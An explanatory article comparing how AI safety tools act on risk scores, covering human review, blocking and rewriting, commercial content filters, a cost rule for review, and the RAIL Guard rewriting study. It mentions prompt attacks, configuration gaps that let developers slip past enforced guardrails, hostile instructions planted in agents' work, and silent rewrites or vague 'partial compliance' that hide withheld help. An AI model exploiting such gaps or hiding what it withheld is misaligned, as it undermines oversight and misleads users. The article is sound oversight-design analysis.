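# Human review and automatic blocking in AI safety tools: designs and evidence from practitioners

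## What a safety tool can do with a risk score

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, write text and increasingly take actions such as running code or sending messages. Companies that deploy them often add a safety tool, which is separate software that examines a user's message, the model's draft answer or a planned action and returns a risk score. The score may be a number or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Someone has to decide how to act on the score, and the options range from storing it in a log that a person may review later to deleting the answer before the user sees it. A practitioner is anyone who uses such a tool in their job, for instance a clinician, a moderator or a security analyst.

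Suppose a phone company runs a support chatbot. Over twenty minutes, a customer mentions not sleeping, mentions a divorce, and then asks to cancel the contract because "I won't be needing it any more". The chatbot drafts a cheerful confirmation with a link to a satisfaction survey. The safety tool gives this draft a self-harm risk of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer may be suicidal, or may be moving abroad.

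### Five designs for the same score

The company could log the reply. The customer receives it, and the software stores the exchange with its score for a practitioner to read later. The score does not affect whether the customer sees the reply, so even a correct score may come too late to help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says of AI monitoring generally that a flag is useful only if it reaches a suitable reviewer, and that a reviewer who works from logs may find that the harm has already happened. If the score is wrongly low, the exchange probably stays unread.

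A log can improve later replies if someone acts on what reviewers find. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and a learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted, with some reason, that their feedback mattered. The course team used it to update the assistant only once. The study covered a single statistics course, so it cannot show how common these problems are, although the set-up is ordinary.

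An advisory tool shows the score to a practitioner, who decides what to do. At the phone company, a support agent who watches several chats sees the 0.8, reads back through the conversation and may take over. The agent can act before the reply goes out or shortly after, depending on how the company sets up the screen. If the score is a false alarm, the agent loses a minute to reading. A score that is wrongly low does harm if the agent takes it as a reason not to check the conversation.

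With an approval prompt, the software holds the reply until a person allows or refuses it, so a false alarm delays what the customer sees. If the company asks for approval only above a certain score, a dangerous reply with a low score never reaches the reviewer. Requiring approval for everything avoids that problem but leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more harmless items they have to approve. Faas and colleagues borrow a distinction from the researchers Kevin Baum and Johann Laux between a person "in the loop", who is a necessary step in producing the output, and a person "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can correct it. A person in the loop who routinely approves every item provides no oversight.

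Blocking is automatic moderation, in which no person reviews the individual draft. Someone chooses a threshold in advance, and when a draft scores above it, the software withholds the draft and sends a fixed message, such as a crisis helpline number. The customer who is emigrating now gets a helpline number instead of a cancellation, and the company may never hear about it. If a dangerous draft scores below the threshold, the software sends it without review.

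The software can also rewrite a reply. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classes blocking and canned replies as hard interventions. Its soft interventions include adding an instruction that guides the model and asking a language model to rewrite the draft without the harmful content. Software still decides before the customer sees the reply, but a false alarm does less harm because the emigrating customer gets a gentler confirmation and a question about how they are doing. The new text can contain a new mistake, however, which nobody will notice unless something checks that version too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a related option, in which the company re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models.

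### Where the score comes from

Most of the scores come from either a classifier or an LLM judge. A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally train one on thousands of examples that people have labeled as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy is never part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to infer the line between safe and unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the phone company later wants to cover eating disorders too, it needs new examples and another round of training.

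An LLM judge is a language model that receives the written criteria together with the item and returns a verdict, often with a written rationale. Changing the rule means editing the text, but each check takes longer. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) timed several tools on the same hardware. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that returns only a verdict, took 0.83 seconds per check on average. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard judges took 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 63 seconds at its highest.

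The slower judge was more accurate than Llama Guard 3. On F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching harmful items and penalises false alarms, Llama Guard 3 averaged 74.6 across six test sets, while the judge averaged 90.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.0 at its highest. The extra minute of reasoning therefore made the judge worse. The makers of a competing product ran these tests, and the results do not settle which kind of tool is better in general. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its judge.

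Customers in a live chat will not wait a minute for each answer, so a tool's speed limits which designs can use it. For self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out content that might be relevant and a slower reasoning judge to examine it. In some cases the judge runs after the reply has been sent, which keeps the conversation fast and still lets OpenAI intervene, though slightly late.

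Neither kind of tool can use context it isn't given. The phone customer's last message is alarming only when read with the earlier ones, so a tool that scores one reply at a time would probably pass the chatbot's reply to it. OpenAI says of its own products that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. The chatbot is also more likely to need checking in long conversations because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, parts of a model's safety training can weaken as the exchange grows.

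### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a tool flags or blocks. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. To work out how many flagged items will turn out to be harmful, a reviewer also needs the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful. The base rate is usually tiny for the most serious harms.

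OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Only some of the replies to those messages are harmful, so 0.05% overstates the base rate of harmful replies to suicidal users. The table still uses 0.05% as the base rate, and shows the results for a million replies checked by a hypothetical tool with a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%.

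| | Tool flags | Tool passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless replies | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| All replies | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,445 flags, 450 are right, or about one in 23. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. On a service where 5% of replies are harmful, the same tool would flag 45,000 harmful replies and 9,500 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags would be right. A buyer therefore learns little from an advertised error rate without knowing the base rate in their own traffic.

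Raising the threshold would reduce the 9,995 false alarms but let more than 50 harmful replies through; lowering it would do the opposite. How bad a false alarm is depends on the tool's design. If the tool blocks replies, 9,995 customers lose a good answer. If it advises, a practitioner reads 23 conversations to find one with a harmful reply, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed reply would do compared with the time the reading takes.

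### When a person adds safety

A person who receives a tool's verdict can rely on it too much or too little. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as failing to correct an AI system's wrong prediction and under-reliance as failing to accept a right one. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the human tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which the practitioner follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, in which the practitioner fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. A support agent who sees a risk score of 0.1 beside the cheerful confirmation and moves on to the next chat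 has made an omission error.

The effect can be very large, even among experts. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 20% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, against 80% when it was right. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures can't be applied directly to a working clinic, but they do show that experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

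Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is more a choice than a fixed flaw, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. Explanations helped on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones. A conversation with a distressed customer has no single right answer, as a maze does, but the argument still fits the support agent reasonably well, because reading twenty minutes of chat history takes far more effort than reading the risk score beside it.

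A reviewer placed after a tool makes the system safer only by catching the tool's errors. A reviewer who agrees with every score leaves the error rates unchanged. Suppose the company blocks the flagged replies in the table unless a reviewer clears them. The reviewer can rescue many of the 9,995 harmless ones, but never sees the 50 harmful replies that the tool missed. If the reviewer also mistakenly clears one in ten of the 450 harmful replies that the tool flagged, another 45 go out, and the system's miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. Customers then get more of their answers, but the system is less safe than the tool alone. To catch the tool's misses, a reviewer would have to read the replies it passed, where about one in 20,000 is harmful.

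*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for catching errors. The errors have to be detectable, the overseer has to be able to spot them, and the available intervention has to work. The paper warns that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Faas and colleagues note that an overseer needs a judgement at least partly separate from the system's own, which may be a reason to let the support agent read the conversation before the 0.8 risk score appears. There is little evidence on remedies, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed results overall, with inconsistent benefits from training overseers or showing them confidence scores.

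The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, which include exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 14 of the Act, in the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that these systems let their human overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

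Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias will help much. The company that provides the system must enable this awareness, but workload, training and fatigue depend on the organisation that uses it. Providers may settle for a printed warning, or they may push overseers into distrusting good outputs. Such under-reliance also harms people.

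### What people and software each bring

The argument for having a person decide is that they can consider context and be held accountable. A support agent can ask the customer whether they are all right, or notice a forwarding address in Lisbon on the account. Someone can also question the agent about the decision afterwards. Shah and colleagues add that people, though much slower than any automated method, may be harder to exploit, since attackers have found wordings that defeat language models' safeguards across many requests. But human reviewers can disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

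Software can check every reply quickly and consistently, at any hour. One person reading a reply a minute would need about eight working years to get through the million replies in the table, while a tool like Llama Guard 3 checks each one in under a second. But software also repeats its mistakes. If a tool fails to recognize hints of suicide from customers who are cancelling a contract, it will make that mistake in every such conversation until somebody finds the problem.

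Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods, including human review, because they tend to fail on somewhat different cases. They describe an arrangement in which a small model screens everything and sends only the uncertain cases to a larger one. The phone company could add a support agent after the larger model. The agent would then see the case scored 0.8, but would never see a dangerous reply that the small model had confidently scored at 0.02.

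## Commercial content filters: the same score used to label or to block

The phone company can use an existing content filter instead of building its own safety tool. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI offer these filters, which are classifiers that a developer can attach to a language model with a few settings or lines of code. Microsoft, Amazon and Google let the developer choose, within limits, whether the filter blocks what it detects or only labels it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that other software calls over the internet, never blocks anything, so a developer who wants blocking has to program it.

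### What the levels measure

Microsoft's filter looks for four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks content graded medium or high in both the user's prompt and the model's answer, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Developers can change the threshold for each category, separately for prompts and answers.

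Severity describes how bad the content is, not how likely the filter is to be right. Microsoft puts personal experiences of self-harm, including seeking professional help, at low severity. Its example is a person who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets that message through. The strictest setting also blocks low-severity content, so a company that chose it to protect against self-harm would block messages from some people asking for help.

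Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, grades confidence instead. Amazon's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories, each rated at a confidence of none, low, medium or high. Five cover harmful content (hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct), and the sixth covers prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The developer sets a "filter strength" for blocking. Low strength blocks only high-confidence detections, while high strength blocks detections of low confidence and above. According to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, from the third-party vendor Turbot, Amazon's console defaults to medium strength for harmful content and high strength for prompt attacks.

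Google's Model Armor also filters by confidence level. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and child sexual abuse material, the last of which is always on. The developer can choose to flag detections at high confidence only, at medium and above, or at low and above. Google advises against the low setting for general harmful content because it flags too much harmless content, and suggests starting with the high setting for hate speech and harassment.

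Neither Amazon nor Google has a separate category for self-harm, which matters to a company worried about suicidal customers. OpenAI has three self-harm categories among its 13, covering depiction or encouragement, stated intent, and instructions. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, each category gets its own confidence score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence.

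"High" has opposite meanings across these products, so developers who switch between them can easily choose the wrong setting. High strength on Amazon blocks the most content, while a high threshold on Microsoft or Google blocks the least. Microsoft's newer guide reverses the labels, calling the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", although the low threshold flags low severity and everything above it. The older guide labels them correctly. A developer who trusted the newer labels and picked high would get the weakest filter other than none at all.

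Two of these filters also lack the context needed to interpret the phone customer's last message. Model Armor checks each prompt and each answer separately and keeps no history of the conversation. For the four harm categories, Microsoft checks the latest user message.

### Choosing between a label and a block

| Filter | Levels measure | Strictest threshold | Label-only setting | Who can stop the blocking |
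|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Severity | Low | Annotate | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon | Confidence | High strength | Detect | The developer, unless an administrator enforces a guardrail |
| Google | Confidence | Low and above | Inspect only | The developer, subject to any minimum the organisation enforces |
| OpenAI | Confidence | The developer's choice | Always on | Nobody needs to |

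In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a single setting determines whether detected content is only labeled or also blocked. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a sample record that reports violence with low confidence, a filter strength of high, and the action "NONE", so the text reaches the user. If the developer changes the action to "BLOCK", the user gets a fixed message instead, even though the classifier's result is the same. Amazon also offers masking, which replaces a name or an email address with a tag, but only for sensitive information.

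Amazon and Google present labelling mainly as a way to test a filter. Amazon added its detect mode in April 2025 so that developers could preview a filter's results before deploying it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). Google Cloud recommends starting with "Inspect only", which is useful only if logging is already on, then studying the logs, adjusting the thresholds and switching to blocking. If the developer doesn't specify a mode, the filter blocks, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*.

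OpenAI's recommended use of its scores comes closer to an advisory tool than a label in a test log does. OpenAI suggests using the scores to fill human review queues, and tells developers to treat them as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that a refusal or other careful answer can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content. A chatbot reply that gently asks a customer about suicidal thoughts could therefore be flagged.

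Harmful text can also reach the customer even when a developer wants it blocked. Model Armor returns a verdict, and the developer's application has to act on it. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a streamed answer runs until the filter detects something, so the customer may already have read part of it. OpenAI's scores arrive only once the whole answer is complete. If Microsoft's filter fails or takes too long, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note that the developer's code has to look for. Microsoft says the filter usually adds a delay of about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs.

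For agents, which are programs that take actions as well as write text, Microsoft's filter can currently only block, and this feature is still in preview. The filter can't label a risky proposed action and let the agent continue while a person reviews the action.

### Who may switch blocking off

Microsoft keeps the most control. Any customer can change the thresholds, but for the four harm categories, labelling without blocking or turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. A small company that is not already a managed customer therefore could not have a person decide every case. Microsoft would still let it raise the threshold to high and turn on labels for the lower severities, so that the filter would block the worst content and leave the medium cases to a reviewer.

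In the customer's organisation, creating a guardrail requires an account owner's permissions. However, programmers can override the configuration the owner assigned by specifying a different existing one in a single request to the model.

On Amazon, a developer can set the action for each category to "NONE" without applying for approval, as AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* shows. Since April 2026, the developer's employer has been able to limit this choice by having a central security team impose a guardrail on every account in the organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Individual accounts can't edit it, and where two guardrails overlap, the stricter one applies. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes one gap in the preview version. Developers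 can tag part of a prompt so that the guardrail checks only that part, unless administrators set the policy to ignore such tags, which the guide's sample policy does not do.

Google lets administrators set a minimum, called a floor, that new filter configurations must meet. But according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's own settings override those inherited from the wider organisation, and a project can disable the inherited floor altogether. Only someone with a special administrator role can change a floor, so the protection depends on who holds that role in each project.

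A company can also attach different actions to different scores. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026), a conference talk, describes how the delivery company DoorDash moderates real-time chat on its marketplace. Fast internal models handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the subtler ones on several dimensions. Staff build rules that act on these scores without writing code, and can test a rule on past data before using it. A rule could, for example, block a message with a high threat score and send one with a moderate harassment score to a support agent. DoorDash credits the design with fewer safety incidents across millions of messages a day, but the published summary of the talk gives no figure for the drop.

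### How much reading a label creates

Suppose the phone company's chatbot now writes 100,000 replies a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 2%. Each day, the filter flags 450 of the 500 harmful replies, missing 50, and also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless ones. The company therefore gets 2,440 flags a day, of which about 18% are correct.

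If reviewers spend two minutes on each flag, they need 4,880 minutes, or about 81 hours, every day. This would take ten people reading for eight hours each without a break. They would spend about 66 of the 81 hours on false alarms. Halving the false positive rate would cut the total to about 48 hours, whereas catching every harmful reply would add less than two hours.

Blocking all the flagged replies would save the 81 hours, but it would also withhold good answers from 1,990 customers a day. The 50 missed replies would go out either way. Vendors rarely publish enough data to make this calculation in advance. Amazon advertises that its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, but its announcement doesn't include a false positive rate.

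### A rule for releasing, reviewing or blocking

The choice depends on how likely a reply is to be harmful and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular reply is harmful. Suppose that sending a harmful reply costs 100 units, that blocking a harmless one costs 2, and that a review costs 1 and always reaches the right answer. A unit could be the price of two minutes of a reviewer's time. The expected cost of each action, meaning its average cost over many similar replies, is then:

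| Action | Expected cost | If *p* = 0.5% | If *p* = 10% | If *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100*p* | 0.5 | 10 | 80 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 2(1 − *p*) | 1.99 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Releasing a reply has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 100*p* is less than 1, which happens when *p* is below 1%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 2(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which happens when *p* is above 50%. The company should release replies with *p* below 1%, review those from 1% to 50%, and block the rest.

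The lower boundary is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, so if a miss cost 1,000 instead of 100, the company should start reviewing at 0.1%. The upper boundary would stay at 50%, because it depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a wrong block. If a wrong block cost 20, as it might for a customer in distress, the company should extend review up to 95%. Rewriting a reply instead of blocking it could reduce the cost of false alarms, which would lower the upper boundary and leave less for people to review.

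Under this rule, the company should review the day's 2,440 flagged replies. Reviewing them costs 2,440 units, blocking them all costs 3,980 because 1,990 of the blocks would be wrong, and releasing them all costs 45,000. Each reply that the filter passed has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful, so the company should release those. A filter that gave a separate probability for each flagged reply would reduce the cost further, because the company could block the replies that were almost certainly harmful and review only the doubtful ones.

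### When the reviewers miss things

The rule so far assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they let through half of the harmful replies they read but never block a harmless one. The expected loss per review is then 1 unit for the work plus 50*p* for the harmful replies that get past the reviewer.

Releasing without review costs less than review when *p* is below 2%. Blocking costs less than review when 2(1 − *p*) is less than 1 + 50*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 1.9%. Together these ranges cover every value of *p*, so review is never the option with the lowest cost. Reviewing the day's flags would cost 24,940 units, more than six times as much as blocking them all.

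With these costs, review is never the lowest-cost choice if reviewers miss more than about 49% of the harmful replies, but much lower miss rates already shrink the range in which it is worthwhile. If reviewers miss 10%, review costs least when the probability that a reply is harmful is between about 1.1% and 8.3%, compared with 1% to 50% if they miss none. The flagged replies have an average probability of 18%, so a company that had to treat them all alike should block them, which would cost 3,980 units, compared with 6,940 for review. Miss rates for human approval are therefore worth measuring, as Anthropic has done with users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

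This result assumes that a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block. If the difference were smaller, imperfect reviewers would be useful over a wider range. The result also assumes that reviewers only make a yes-or-no decision, so it leaves out any benefit from a support agent reading a flagged conversation and then writing a better reply or telephoning the customer.

### What the costs and scores leave out

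The rule needs a probability, which the filters don't supply. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, and an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer page *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* says they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that about 80% of the replies scored 0.8 are harmful. Microsoft's severity levels are even further from probabilities, because they rate how harmful a reply appears to be, and a reply rated severe can be harmless if the filter has misclassified it.

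A company can calibrate the scores itself by having people judge a sample of replies at each score and counting how many are harmful. The work is slow near the lower boundary. If 1% of replies there are harmful, a sample of 300 would contain about three harmful ones, but it could easily contain one or five by chance. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, so policies based on the scores may need recalibrating.

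The calculation also leaves out delay. With 2,440 flags in the queue, the company may have to send flagged replies before reviewing them. If a late review prevents only half of the harm on average, review costs 1 + 50*p* even when reviewers make no mistakes, the same as with reviewers who missed half of the harmful replies. Under these costs, the company shouldn't use review in either case.

The figures of 100 and 2 are harder to defend than the arithmetic. They imply that preventing one harmful reply is worth blocking up to 50 good ones. That may be reasonable for an insult, but nobody has a convincing figure for a suicide. A company can at least set different figures for each category, since the filters score the categories separately.

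The company pays the reviewers, but wrong blocks hurt customers, so a company that counts only its own expenses will block too much. Adding everything into one total can also hide unfairness between groups of customers. Microsoft trains and tests its text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages, and warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in others. Polish is not one of the eight, so Polish-speaking customers could lose far more good answers than English-speaking ones while the company's total cost barely changed.

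## RAIL Guard: rewriting a failing answer instead of blocking it

Rewriting a reply is softer than blocking it and should let the customer keep whatever was good in the answer. In *RAIL Guard*, published in July 2026, Verma, Prasun and Kumar test this idea with a product from their own company, Responsible AI Labs.

### How the loop works

RAIL Guard scores an answer from 0 to 10 on each of eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. A fast mode uses small classifiers and simple checks, while a slower mode uses an LLM judge that also explains each score and suggests improvements. The system then compares the overall score with a threshold, which was 7 in the experiments.

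If the answer falls short, a language model rewrites it using feedback on which dimensions failed and why. This can be the original model (self-repair) or a separate, safety-tuned model that Responsible AI Labs runs. The system scores the new version and repeats the process if necessary, up to three times in the experiments.

For the phone customer who "won't be needing it any more", the judge might flag that the cheerful confirmation ignores a possible sign of suicidal intent. But RAIL Guard rewrites the reply only if its overall score is low enough. If all eight dimensions counted equally, a reply that scored 2 for safety and 8 for everything else would average 7.25 and go out unchanged. Developers can change the weights, according to *RAIL Score Python SDK*, the company's page for its software kit. An example there gives safety 30% of the total, which would lower the same reply's score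 to 6.2.

### What the failing answers got wrong

Verma and colleagues gave 1,200 prompts to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts covered healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. After some outputs dropped out, 4,276 answers remained, and 426 (10.0%) scored below 7.

Only 0.9% of all the answers failed on safety, while 93.0% failed on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. The last three dimensions cover things like citing sources, acknowledging that an AI wrote the text and including varied perspectives. Of the 426 failing answers, 175 were about programming and 129 about law. Code without sources is a very different problem from a careless reply to a suicidal customer, so the experiment is mainly about answer quality and provides little direct evidence on serious harm.

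Verma and colleagues call the three dimensions "structural" because rewriting a single answer does little for them. They call the other five "fixable", and they report results both ways.

### Retrying, repairing and replacing

| Method | Reached the threshold, all eight dimensions | Reached it, five fixable dimensions | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and retry, without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
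| Self-repair by the original model | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewrite by the separate safety model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Almost half of the failing answers passed when the model tried again without feedback. Some of these passes were probably luck, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the scores bunch so closely around their average of 7.45 that a small change can turn a fail into a pass. The benefit of the feedback is therefore the gap between self-repair and retrying, which is about 11 percentage points on all eight dimensions and 7 on the fixable five. The paper's abstract makes the gap look larger by giving 86.6% for self-repair on five dimensions and 49.1% for retrying on all eight.

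In customer support, retrying and self-repair each fixed 21 of the 22 failing answers, and the separate model fixed all 22. The sample is tiny, but it gives the phone company little reason to pay for a separate model when its own chatbot could try again.

The separate model had a much higher success rate, but an LLM judge found its rewrites less useful than the original failing answers. Averaged across helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone, the originals scored 4.70 out of 5 and the rewrites 3.65, a fall of 22.3%. The rewrites also strayed further from the original meaning than the self-repaired answers did. The separate model had instructions to satisfy all eight dimensions, so it was in effect writing to meet the criteria its answers were checked against.

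Self-repair does not seem to have made the answers less useful. The paper supports this with a statistical test (p = 0.177), but the test compares self-repair with retrying, not with the original answers.

Self-repair left 169 answers below the threshold. In 112 of them the structural dimensions kept the score low, and in 21 the rewrite made the answer worse (12% of the failed repairs and 5% of all answers that went through self-repair). A developer can guard against worse rewrites by keeping the original and comparing scores, though that works only if the damage lowers the score. A company that uses a rewriter also still needs a rule for blocking answers that fail after three rounds or sending them to human review.

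The cost rule for content filters can include rewriting. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 2,440 replies a day, of which 450 were harmful, and blocking them all cost 3,980 units. Suppose that rewriting a harmless reply costs 0.5 units in lost usefulness, a quarter of the cost of blocking it, and that a reply which stays harmful still costs 100. Rewriting the 1,990 harmless replies would cost 995 units, so rewriting costs less than blocking only if fewer than 30 of the 450 harmful replies, or about 7%, stay harmful. The separate model's failure rate of 3.1% is below that threshold, but it is based on answers with an overall score under 7, and nobody counted how many harmful answers stayed harmful.

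### Who judged the results

Responsible AI Labs releases the software kit free under an open-source licence, but using it requires a key to the company's scoring service and uses up credits. RAIL Guard uses the company's scores to identify failing answers, guide the rewriting and check whether it worked. If the scorer doesn't detect a kind of harm, the loop won't repair it and the results won't show it.

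The scores also depend on the mode used. Scores from the fast and slow modes correlate at only 0.456, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so switching modes could change which answers fail. Verma and colleagues call the system's confidence estimates well calibrated because 26.2% of the least confident quarter of answers failed, against 0.56% of the most confident quarter. But those failures are the scorer's own verdicts, so the comparison doesn't establish that the verdicts are right.

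GPT-5.2, one of the four models under test, judged usefulness. Three subject experts wrote the content prompts and annotators labeled the agent scenarios, but no practitioner used the tool or judged a rewritten answer. Verma and colleagues say that future work should compare their scores with expert judgements. They have published their prompts and scores, so an outside group could make that comparison.

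### Checking an agent's actions

RAIL Guard can also check an agent's tool calls, which are requests to run other software, for example to send an email or change a file. Before a call runs, the system examines it along with the agent's reasoning and returns "allow", "warn" or "block". If the system blocks the call, the agent can use the system's explanation to revise its plan. Verma and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios with the same four models.

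Without any check, the rate of unsafe executions was 10.6%. Checking only the agent's text reduced it to 8.1%, checking the proposed call reduced it to 7.7%, and adding plan revision reduced it to 7.1%. Chance would rarely produce the full drop of a third (p = 0.007), but it could easily produce the last drop from 7.7% to 7.1% (p = 0.614). The experiment therefore supports checking actions before they run, but provides little evidence that revising the plan reduces unsafe executions further.

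Unsafe rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the text check alone, at 2.4%, while GPT-5.3 was still at 14.0% with plan revision on. In system administration the rate was 16.5% even with every protection, and Verma and colleagues recommend involving a person when an agent uses high-risk tools there. They report that the checks did not reduce task completion, but the paper's text gives a completion rate of about 70% and a figure caption gives 34% to 38%. Both sets of figures are fairly stable across the conditions, but the discrepancy makes it unclear how much work the agents finished.

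*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found a clearer benefit from revision. It tested a guardrail that could have an agent update its plan instead of abandoning it. When attackers inserted hostile instructions into the agent's work, agents with this guardrail completed more of their original tasks than agents with guardrails that mostly blocked, and the attacks still rarely succeeded. The designers of this system also tested it themselves. The type of threat may explain the different results, since an agent under attack has a legitimate task to return to, and there may be no such task when the user wants something dangerous.

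### What a silent rewrite hides

Developers using RAIL Guard can see whether it has rewritten an answer, but the customer finds out only if the developer chooses to show it. If a rewrite replaces the exact steps for cancelling a contract with general advice to contact support, the customer will probably assume that the chatbot doesn't have the steps. A block is more annoying, but at least the customer knows to look elsewhere.

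An auditor who reads only the answers that customers received can also conclude that the underlying model is far better than it is. With the separate model switched on, 13 of the 4,276 answers would remain below the threshold, or 0.3% instead of 10.0%, but the failures would return if the rewriter broke down. RAIL Guard keeps a history of each round, so an auditor with access to it could compare the versions. That history needs to include the original answer and its scores, because an auditor can't tell from the final text alone what the software removed.

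User satisfaction won't expose the problem either. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated ways of handling risky requests. They liked full compliance best, even when assigned to play users with harmful motives, so their approval is a poor guide to safety. Among the responses that withheld something, they preferred "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative and never mentions refusing. It provoked less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal, and participants even rated it as more transparent. Because they were playing roles and reading single prewritten answers, the study can't show how people feel when they later discover that an answer held something back.

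Companies differ on how much to disclose. When OpenAI began moving sensitive ChatGPT messages to other models in September 2025, its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets Claude decline without giving its reasons but asks it to make clear when it is not fully helping (quoted in thezvi, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal visible and adds an explanation and safer alternatives. A rewriter could likewise add a note that it has left something out.

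### Training a model to give the safer answer first

OpenAI's "safe completions" try to make the later rewrite unnecessary. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. During training, one model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

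reward = helpfulness × safety

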